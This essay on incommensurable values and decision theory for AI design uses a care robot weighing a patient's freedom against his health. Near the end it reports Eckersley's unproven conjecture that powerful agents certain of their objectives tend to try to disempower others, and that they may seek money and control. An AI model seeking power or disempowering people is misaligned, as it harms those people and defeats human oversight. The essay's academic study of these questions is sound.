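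Participants thought better of the administrator if he deliberated for a long time over which of two children to save, whichever child he chose. But they thought worse of him for deliberating when the choice was between Johnny and the money, even if he finally saved Johnny, apparently because they believed a decent person would not need to think about it.

This supports Raz's claim that people treat a refusal to compare as a sign of good character, but gives much less support to the view that lives and money are incomparable. Participants who condemned the administrator for hesitating presumably thought Johnny's life was far more important than $1 million, which is itself a comparison. In the tragic version, both options involved a child's life, so people can evidently find a choice agonising even when the values at stake don't differ in kind. Two options can be equally terrible, as they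 may be when a parent must choose between two children.

The experiments also cannot show whether the taboo is justified, because outrage is evidence only of what people hold sacred. The hospital's other needs might include equipment that would save several children, and some of them could die if the administrator never considers this. Health services that count quality-adjusted life years make such comparisons openly. In the nineteenth century, many Americans thought it shameful to buy life insurance because it put a price on a death, but few people think so now.

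### What choices reveal

Supporters of a common scale can point out that people trade off different goods every day. Suppose a builder accepts an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death each year for £300 more in annual pay. If 10,000 builders did the same, together they would earn an extra £3 million a year, and on average one more of them would die. An economist might say that the builders value a life at £3 million.

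The figure is useful for deciding whether to buy safety rails, but it is a rate of exchange only for small risks. The builder would probably not accept £3 million in return for certain death. His choice of job also doesn't show that he compared safety and money on a common scale. He may have taken the job because it was near his home, or because his brother worked there.

A second argument is that an outstanding example of one value is clearly better than a feeble example of another. Mozart was more creative than Talentlessi, a very bad sculptor imagined in Chang's *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice* (2005). This is a strong objection to the view that different values are never comparable, but it shows only that some pairs can be ranked, not how far apart they are or how Mozart compares with Michelangelo.

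Even a ranking that seems obvious, such as a human life over a good meal, can depend on the situation. A doctor in an emergency room who could save lives for 20 hours a day may reasonably work for 16 and spend some of the rest having dinner. Chang uses this case to argue that values have no fixed order in the abstract, and that their ranking depends on what matters in the choice, which for the doctor includes having a life of her own. A designer who learned from emergencies alone that life always outranks food would therefore have a bad rule for planning the doctor's week.

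The most formal argument that different values can be compared relies on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. If someone meets its four conditions, a utility function represents her preferences, however many values she cares about. But one condition is completeness, which requires her to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Dora doesn't prefer either the law job or the orchestra, and she isn't indifferent, because then the extra £500 would decide the matter. The theorem therefore assumes what the small-improvement argument is meant to disprove.

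Dora must eventually take one of the jobs, but that single choice won't show what she prefers, because it could be a guess or a whim. Repeated choices give more information, but a statistical model can still turn them into misleading numbers. Suppose Dora chooses between each pair of careers 100 times, picking at random when she has no preference. She chooses L+ over L 95 times, having misread the offer the other five times. She chooses each law job over the orchestra 50 times.

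Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these choices gives scores of about 0.66 for L+, 0 for the orchestra and −0.66 for L.

| Choice | How often Dora makes it | What the scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| L+ over L | 95% | 79% |
| L+ over the orchestra | 50% | 66% |
| The orchestra over L | 50% | 66% |

Dora does not consider the orchestra better than the first law job or worse than the second, but someone who saw only the scores would conclude that she holds both views. The model ranks the three careers because it can only produce rankings. A designer would notice the problem only by checking the predictions against the choices.

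Even a perfect fit to someone's choices may not reveal a value that existed before she chose. Chang thinks that when options are on a par, people can commit to one and so give themselves a new reason to choose it. If Dora commits to music, she may turn down much larger salaries from then on. An observer could work out an accurate exchange rate between music and money from these refusals, but the rate would result from her decision and so could not have guided it.

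One can also argue that Dora ought to complete her preferences, because people with incomplete preferences may make a series of choices that leaves them worse off. This could be a good reason for her to adopt an exchange rate even if no rate was correct beforehand, just as countries have good reason to pick a side of the road to drive on.

### What a single number would have to represent

Suppose one of the care robot's two sets of ratings stands for the patient's freedom, with a weight of w, and the other for his health, with a weight of 1 − w. As before, the robot presses him (B) if w is low, asks again in an hour (C) only if w is close to one half, accepts his refusal (A) if w is high, and never calls his son (D).

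If we struggle to compare freedom with health only because we lack knowledge, one value of w is correct and the formula could in principle be exactly right. The designer should then treat w like any other uncertain quantity. She can collect evidence about it, although she may never know whether her estimate is good enough to separate A from C.

On the vagueness reading, several weights are acceptable and none is uniquely correct. If they run from 0.4 to 0.6, each of A, B and C comes first on some of them, so none of the three is definitely best. D is definitely worse than A and C, because its total is lower than theirs on every acceptable weight. A designer who sets w to 0.5 has picked one sharpening. Her formula reliably places D below A and C, but its ranking of C above A depends on that choice.

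Parity is a more serious problem for the formula. If A and C are on a par, neither is better and they are not equal, but for any two totals, either one is higher or they are equal. Rounding the totals doesn't help. If the designer rounds until Dora's law job and the orchestra score the same, the law job with the extra £500 will probably get that score too, although it is clearly better than the law job without it.

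She could replace each number with a range and say that one option is better only if its whole range is above the other's. But if the law job is rated 45 to 55 and the improved one 46 to 56, the ranges overlap, and again the improvement doesn't count as better. Chang examines other rules for comparing ranges and argues, with a mathematical proof, that no reasonable version can represent parity.

If freedom and health are incomparable in Raz's sense, the totals are wrong for the same reason, and there is no fourth relation for a better formula to represent. The designer could still defend her weights as a convention. According to Chang, Aristotle hinted that a stipulated unit such as money might measure different goods well enough for practical purposes, although he denied that they have a true common measure. But the designer would have to justify the convention by its results or fairness,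 because there would be no fact about the relative value of freedom and health for the weights to match.

Rabinowicz notes that a more complex representation might still be possible, such as a list of numbers for each item. The robot could keep each option's ratings for freedom and health as a pair: (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B, (0.5, 0.55) for C and (0.5, 0) for D. It could then rank A above D, because A is better for freedom and no worse for health, and C above D, because C is better for health and no worse for freedom. These pairs don't require an exchange rate between freedom and health, but without one the robot can no longer choose the option with the largest total.

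## Choosing when there is no common scale

The care robot's designer may know roughly how to weigh freedom against health, even without an exact exchange rate between them. For example, she may be sure only that the patient's freedom deserves between 50 and 70 per cent of the weight.

### A set of utility functions

One way to use this partial knowledge is to give the robot a set of utility functions instead of one. An option is at least as good as another if every function in the set rates it at least as highly, and better if at least one function also rates it higher. If some functions rate the first option higher and others rate the second higher, the robot has no preference between them.

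This amounts to dropping completeness, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions. Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves thought it "very dubious" whether completeness was appropriate, as McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) note in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*. In *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved that preferences between gambles that meet the other standard conditions can be represented by a set of utility functions, provided the space of outcomes is mathematically well-behaved. McCarthy and colleagues found that independence and a form of continuity do not always guarantee such a set when there are uncountably many outcomes, but they do for a robot with a finite list of outcomes.

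The functions may express one person's imprecise trade-offs. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) mentions another reading, in which they stand for several people, each with complete preferences. The robot then prefers only what they all accept.

For the refused medicine, each weight on freedom between 0.5 and 0.7 gives one function. With the same pairs of ratings as before, the functions at the two ends give these totals:

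| Option | Total with 0.5 on freedom | Total with 0.7 on freedom |
|---|---|---|
| A: accept | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| B: press | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| C: ask again | 0.525 | 0.515 |
| D: call son | 0.25 | 0.35 |

Each total changes linearly with the weight, so the designer only needs to check the two ends of the weight's range. C scores higher than B at both ends, and A scores higher than D at both ends, so the designer can drop B and D. A and C remain because each scores higher than the other at one end.

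Now suppose the robot could bring a cup of tea when it asks again, which adds 0.01 to both ratings of C. This option, C+, scores higher than C under every function, but its totals are 0.535 and 0.525, so it still ranks neither above nor below A. Dora's preferences between the law and the orchestra had the same pattern, which no single list of numbers can reproduce.

A wider set of weights can leave more options open. With weights from 0.4 to 0.6, B also remains an option. If the designer allows every weight from 0 to 1, this rules out only D.

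### Ways to choose among the remaining options

The robot could take any option that is not worse than another. This excludes clear mistakes, but two patients who refuse the same drug in the same circumstances may get different treatment, and the robot could not give either of them a reason for the difference.

A stricter rule permits only options that come first on at least one function. The two rules give different results for some compromises. Suppose the weights ran from 0.4 to 0.6 and both ratings of C were again 0.45, so that no weights could put C first. Neither A nor B would beat C on every function, since each falls to 0.4 on some function. The stricter rule would therefore forbid C (asking again), and the looser one would allow it.

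With a priority rule, the designer ranks the values and lets a lower one count only when the options tie on those above it. If freedom comes first, the robot accepts the refusal. She needs no exchange rate, but the smallest difference in freedom now outweighs any difference in health, and if she measures freedom finely, exact ties will hardly ever occur. She could treat small differences as ties, but that can make the robot's preferences circular. Suppose three options have these ratings, and a difference of less than 0.07 in freedom counts as a tie:

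| Option | Freedom | Health |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.50 | 0.9 |
| Y | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| Z | 0.60 | 0.3 |

X and Y tie on freedom, so the choice between them depends on health, and X is better on health. Y beats Z in the same way. But Z beats X on freedom, because their freedom ratings differ by 0.10.

Minimum thresholds avoid this because they only require an option to be good enough on each value. If the robot must achieve at least 0.4 for both freedom and health, only C passes. If the minimums are 0.6, nothing passes, and if they are 0, everything does, so the designer needs another rule for those cases. Thresholds can also let a tiny difference on one value outweigh a large difference on another. With minimums of 0.4, an option rated 0.39 for freedom and 1 for health fails, while one rated 0.4 for both passes.

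Finally, the robot can refer the choice to a person. Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist, lists this as one of several responses to an undecided comparison in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019). The others are to do nothing, choose at random, search for a clearly better action, treat the options as equally good, or do research that might settle the question. He thinks none of them is ideal. For the care robot, doing nothing means accepting the refusal. Treating A and C as equally good would also be a mistake, because the cup of tea would then be enough to settle the choice.

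Referral takes time, and somebody has to decide whom to ask. The nurse may press the patient, and the son may want the robot to leave the patient alone. Eckersley also warns that people often miss important ethical principles and are too reluctant to question the tools that advise them. If the robot lists C first, a tired nurse may approve it without checking it. Still, if Chang is right that people can give themselves a reason by committing to one of two options on a par, the patient can supply a reason that the robot's functions don't contain.

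### Trading down

The robot can lose out over several decisions, as Dora did when she changed careers twice and ended up £500 worse off. Suppose it plans to ask again and bring tea (C+). The son suggests leaving his father alone (A), so the robot switches to that. The nurse then suggests asking again after all, but the tea trolley has gone, so the robot switches to asking without tea (C). The rule permits both switches, even though every function rates C below C+.

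Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, describe a version in which the agent loses money. She has no preference between A and B or between A and B+, but prefers B+ to B. She swaps A for B, pays ten cents to exchange B for B+, then swaps B+ for A. She now has A again but is ten cents poorer, and she may repeat the same trades.

This objection is weaker than it first appears, because the robot is only permitted to make its swaps, whereas someone with circular preferences has a reason to make each losing trade. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, note that such money-pump arguments need more assumptions against incomplete preferences than against circular ones. But a designer will want more assurance that her robot will decline the swaps.

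Bales and colleagues mention two possible repairs: the robot could make a plan and stick to it, or it could take its past decisions into account. For example, it might refuse any option that is worse than one it has already given up. Having given up C+, it would then keep A when the nurse offers C. A third repair is to look ahead. *why not subagents*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes a defence of the Caprice Rule, which lets an agent choose freely between unranked options when the available trades do not form a money pump. Its defender concedes that the agent must consider more than its present step. In *Pick the sugar*, Bradley also argues that someone with incomplete preferences can choose rationally over time, though he concludes that the relation between preference and permission is subtler than theorists usually assume.

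These repairs make the right choice depend on past choices. A robot that has given up C+ must refuse C, while a second robot with the same options but a different history may accept it. The designer also has to decide when an old decision stops counting. It would be odd if turning down a cup of tea on Monday ruled out asking again on Friday, but if the memory lasts only an hour, the nurse can get around the rule by waiting an hour.

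### Two sealed envelopes

Uncertainty raises a problem even for a single choice, which philosophers now call opaque sweetening. Caspar Hare, a philosopher at MIT, presented it in *Take the sugar* (2010). In Dora's version, someone tosses a coin to decide which of two sealed envelopes holds the law contract and which holds the orchestra contract, then adds £500 to the right-hand envelope. Dora must choose without knowing how the coin fell.

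| Envelope | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Law + £500 | Orchestra + £500 |
| Left | Orchestra | Law |

May she take the left envelope? Both envelopes give her an even chance of each career, and the right one adds £500, so it seems foolish not to take the right one. Yet she would not prefer it if she could see inside both. If the coin landed heads, she would be choosing between law with £500 and the orchestra, and if it landed tails, between the orchestra with £500 and law. She has no preference in either case.

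Hare leans towards a theory he calls prospectism, which permits an action only if it has the highest expected utility under at least one way of completing the person's preferences. Every completion ranks each career with £500 above the same career without it, so the right envelope always has the higher expected utility and Dora must take it. A robot that compares gambles by their expected totals on each function in its set will also take the right envelope. A designer who adopts the set therefore takes a side in this dispute, perhaps unintentionally.

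Bales and colleagues take the other side. They hold that an action is permissible if, however the world turns out, its result is no worse than that of any alternative, which allows Dora to take either envelope. They also attack Hare's argument that the money is a reason for the right envelope and nothing is a reason for the left. In their counterexample, a charity puts a voucher for a suit shop in one box and a voucher for a casual clothes shop in the other:

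| Box | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Suit voucher + suit + $1 | Casual voucher + $1 |
| Left | Casual voucher + suit | Suit voucher |

You would much rather have the casual voucher with a suit than any other result, because you would then be dressed for both work and the beach. The left box is therefore the better choice. But if you list the attractions separately, both boxes offer the same chances of each voucher and of a suit, and only the right box has the dollar. Counting reasons separately favors the right box, which is the wrong answer because the value of the suit depends on what comes with it.

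Francis and Gustafsson defend taking the money by an argument that does not count reasons separately. It starts from the thought that, when one result is at least as good as another in every respect, Dora shouldn't care which of them goes with heads and which with tails. Suppose unemployment is worse for her than either career in every respect. Consider four gambles over three equally likely events:

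| Gamble | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Law | Orchestra | Unemployed |
| 2 | Unemployed | Orchestra | Law |
| 3 | Orchestra | Unemployed | Law |
| 4 | Orchestra | Law | Unemployed |

Each gamble differs from the one before only by swapping unemployment with a career, so Dora is indifferent at every step, and therefore indifferent between gambles 1 and 4. Those two gambles have the same result under event 3, so she can ignore that event. They otherwise differ only in which of the other two events gives her law and which gives her orchestra, so she should be indifferent about which career goes with which side of the coin. She can therefore imagine swapping the contracts in the left envelope's row of the first table. The right envelope then gives her the same career as the left plus £500, whether the coin lands heads or tails, so she should prefer it.

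Someone can resist this argument by rejecting the sure-thing principle, a close relative of independence, which lets Dora ignore events that have the same result whichever option she picks. *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) also favours taking the sweetened gamble. However, *Hard Choices Made Harder* proves that no decision theory for such preferences can satisfy a handful of plausible constraints together, so every position here must give up at least one of them.

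The case for the money seems stronger, but it commits the designer to another surprising result. In an example from Francis and Gustafsson, someone chooses between two job packages. The first offers $160,000 and 35 days' holiday. The second is a gamble, with an even chance of $100,000 and 55 days or $200,000 and 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, so someone who values both money and holiday in proportion to their amount will prefer the first package. But if she can't value a day's holiday more precisely than between $1,000 and $4,000, she prefers the first package to the gamble even though she has no preference between that package and either of the gamble's possible results.

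*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) describes a set of functions that avoids this. One function gives 1 to every package with at least $160,000 and at least 35 days, and 0 to all others. Another gives 0 to every package with at most those amounts, and 1 to all others. The first function favours the sure package and the second favours the gamble, so the set gives no preference between them. However, the set includes some very crude functions and gives less guidance on other choices.

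### Eckersley's case against a single ordering

So far, the reason for leaving options unranked has been that some values lack an exchange rate. Eckersley gives a different reason, based on impossibility theorems about populations. One, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, uses four conditions that many people find attractive. Suppose a thousand people have wonderful lives, at a welfare level of 90.

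1. Making everyone better off and adding people whose lives are worth living does not make a population worse. So a thousand people at 91 and a vast number at 1 are no worse than the original thousand.
2. If the number of badly off people is large enough, it is at least as good for everyone to have the same welfare, slightly above the lowest level. So everyone at 2 is at least as good as the unequal population.
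3. If two equal populations are the same size, the one with higher welfare is better. So everyone at 3 is better than everyone at 2.
4. Some population of very happy people is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living. If the original thousand are such a population, they are at least as good as everyone at 3.

The comparisons form a circle, so no complete ranking can satisfy all four conditions. The usual response is to give up one condition, but Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build that choice into a powerful system while people disagree so much about which one to reject. He concludes that machine learning researchers should not use completely ordered objectives when the stakes are high.

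He suggests two replacements. The first is a partial order, which leaves some pairs undecided. He proves that at least two of the comparisons in such a circle must be undecided, because if only one were, the others would settle it. The second is to assign probabilities to rankings. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four conditions, so the conditions' probabilities of being violated add up to at least 1, and at least one condition has a 25 per cent or greater chance of being violated. With n conditions, that minimum is 1/n.

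A system with probabilities over the utility functions could take the action most likely to be best if that action leads by a set margin, and otherwise ask a person. Suppose the care robot's designer thinks every weight on freedom from 0.4 to 0.6 is equally likely. A then has a 38 per cent chance of being best, B 37 per cent and C 25 per cent, so with a margin of 10 points the robot asks. If it averaged the functions instead, it would use a weight of 0.5 and choose C, the action least likely to be best. Averaging would also give it a complete ranking again, so uncertainty about the objective avoids such a ranking only if the decision rule doesn't average the functions.

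A care robot will rarely have to compare populations, but Eckersley points out that systems for allocating doctors' time or medical tests already affect how long people live and whether they have children. The theorem doesn't show that every complete ranking is mistaken, because someone with good grounds for rejecting one of the four conditions could still rank every population. The argument therefore depends on how unsure we ought to be about the conditions.

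Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents that are certain of their open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, while those that are uncertain of their objectives will do so only if others threaten a wide range of objectives. He doesn't prove either conjecture. Money and control may be useful under every function in an agent's set, and uncertainty would then not make the agent reluctant to seek them.

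### Whether the weights come back

Some learning agents keep a separate score for each objective and retain the whole Pareto set instead of adding the scores. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, considers this a real improvement, but says that such methods "defer commensuration; they do not eliminate it". When the agent acts, it must pick one option from the set, and he argues that it can do so only through an implicit weighting, an arbitrary choice or a human decision. An implicit weighting restores the common scale, an arbitrary choice can't be said to follow human values, and it is impractical for a human to make every decision.

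The objection about implicit weighting applies to some of the rules above more than others. A priority rule ranks the values, but there may be no finite weights that reproduce it. A threshold rule can select the compromise rated 0.45 on both values, which no weighted sum would select over A and B. If the robot picks at random between A and C, and still does so after someone adds the cup of tea, no single weight fits its choices. All of these rules require value judgments, because someone has to set the priorities, the minimums or the list of permitted options. But judging that 0.4 is enough freedom is different from judging how much health a unit of freedom is worth.

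An arbitrary choice is also less damaging than Spizzirri suggests. The robot has already excluded every option that is worse than another on all the functions. If the remaining options are on a par or incomparable, none is better than the others, and tossing a coin is no more a failure for the robot than it would be for Dora. The objection to choosing arbitrarily is much stronger if one option is better and the designer doesn't know which.

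The robot needs to ask people only when its functions disagree. Asking about every action would be hopeless. With weights from 0.5 to 0.7, nobody has to consider pressing the patient or calling his son. Spizzirri also applies the is-ought objection to the answers people give. The objection is fair when a company treats a stranger's answer as evidence of the correct weights, but it has less force when the patient decides about his own medicine, because the fact that he made the decision is a reason to respect it.

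He argues more broadly against any objective that stays fixed while the system acts in the world. He thinks retraining only replaces one fixed objective with another. Instead, the system's values, and even the concepts it uses to understand them, should develop through its dealings with people. He leaves open whether anyone can build such a system. Even a robot whose values are still developing would have to decide what to do when the patient refuses.

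### Reading weights from behaviour

If a machine's designers have not stated its trade-offs, an observer can try to infer them. Bontempi (2025), in *Ethics2vec*, proposes a method that works from what the machine does. He starts with a machine that makes yes-or-no decisions, such as a car that brakes when a sensor score passes a threshold. It can brake for a harmless object (a false positive) or fail to brake for a pedestrian (a false negative). If its threshold minimises the average loss, then

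L_FP / L_FN = slope × (P_P / P_N)

L_FP is the loss from braking for a harmless object, L_FN is the loss from failing to brake for a pedestrian, and P_P and P_N are the proportions of pedestrians and harmless objects. When the threshold falls slightly, the car brakes for a larger share of pedestrians and a larger share of harmless objects. The slope is the first increase divided by the second.

Suppose the car meets 100 pedestrians and 9,900 harmless objects. With a slightly lower threshold, it would brake for 0.2 per cent more of the pedestrians and 1 per cent more of the objects, or on average 0.2 more pedestrians and 99 more objects. If the present threshold is the best one by the car's own standard, the benefit of braking for those extra pedestrians must equal the harm of braking for those extra objects. That standard therefore counts hitting a pedestrian as about 99/0.2 = 495 times as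 bad as braking for nothing.

For a machine that chooses from a continuous range, Bontempi measures how each risk changes with a small change in the action. Suppose a car settles on a speed at which driving one kilometre an hour faster would raise the risk of an accident by 0.001 and lower the risk of being late by 0.01. Its choice gives an accident ten times the weight of lateness. Bontempi tested the first method on 20 simulated agents, and it recovered their ratios. He applied the second to ten simulated ways of driving 250 kilometres in four hours, but has not tried it on a real car.

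Bontempi presents this as a way to deal with incommensurable values, but he assumes that the machine minimises a weighted sum. The method can therefore estimate the weights if they exist, but it cannot show that they do. If engineers limited a car to 50 kilometres an hour because the law requires it, the method would still produce a ratio between the weights of accidents and lateness from that speed.

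In Bontempi's example, engineers train a car in the Arizona desert, where collisions are unlikely, and a driver then uses it in the centre of Naples. He says that if she accepts its driving style, she implicitly gives human life less weight than the designers did. But she may just not know how it was trained. The car drives the same way in both places while the inferred ratio changes, so measuring that ratio in several cities would show whether the car was trading one risk against the other or only repeating a fixed driving style.
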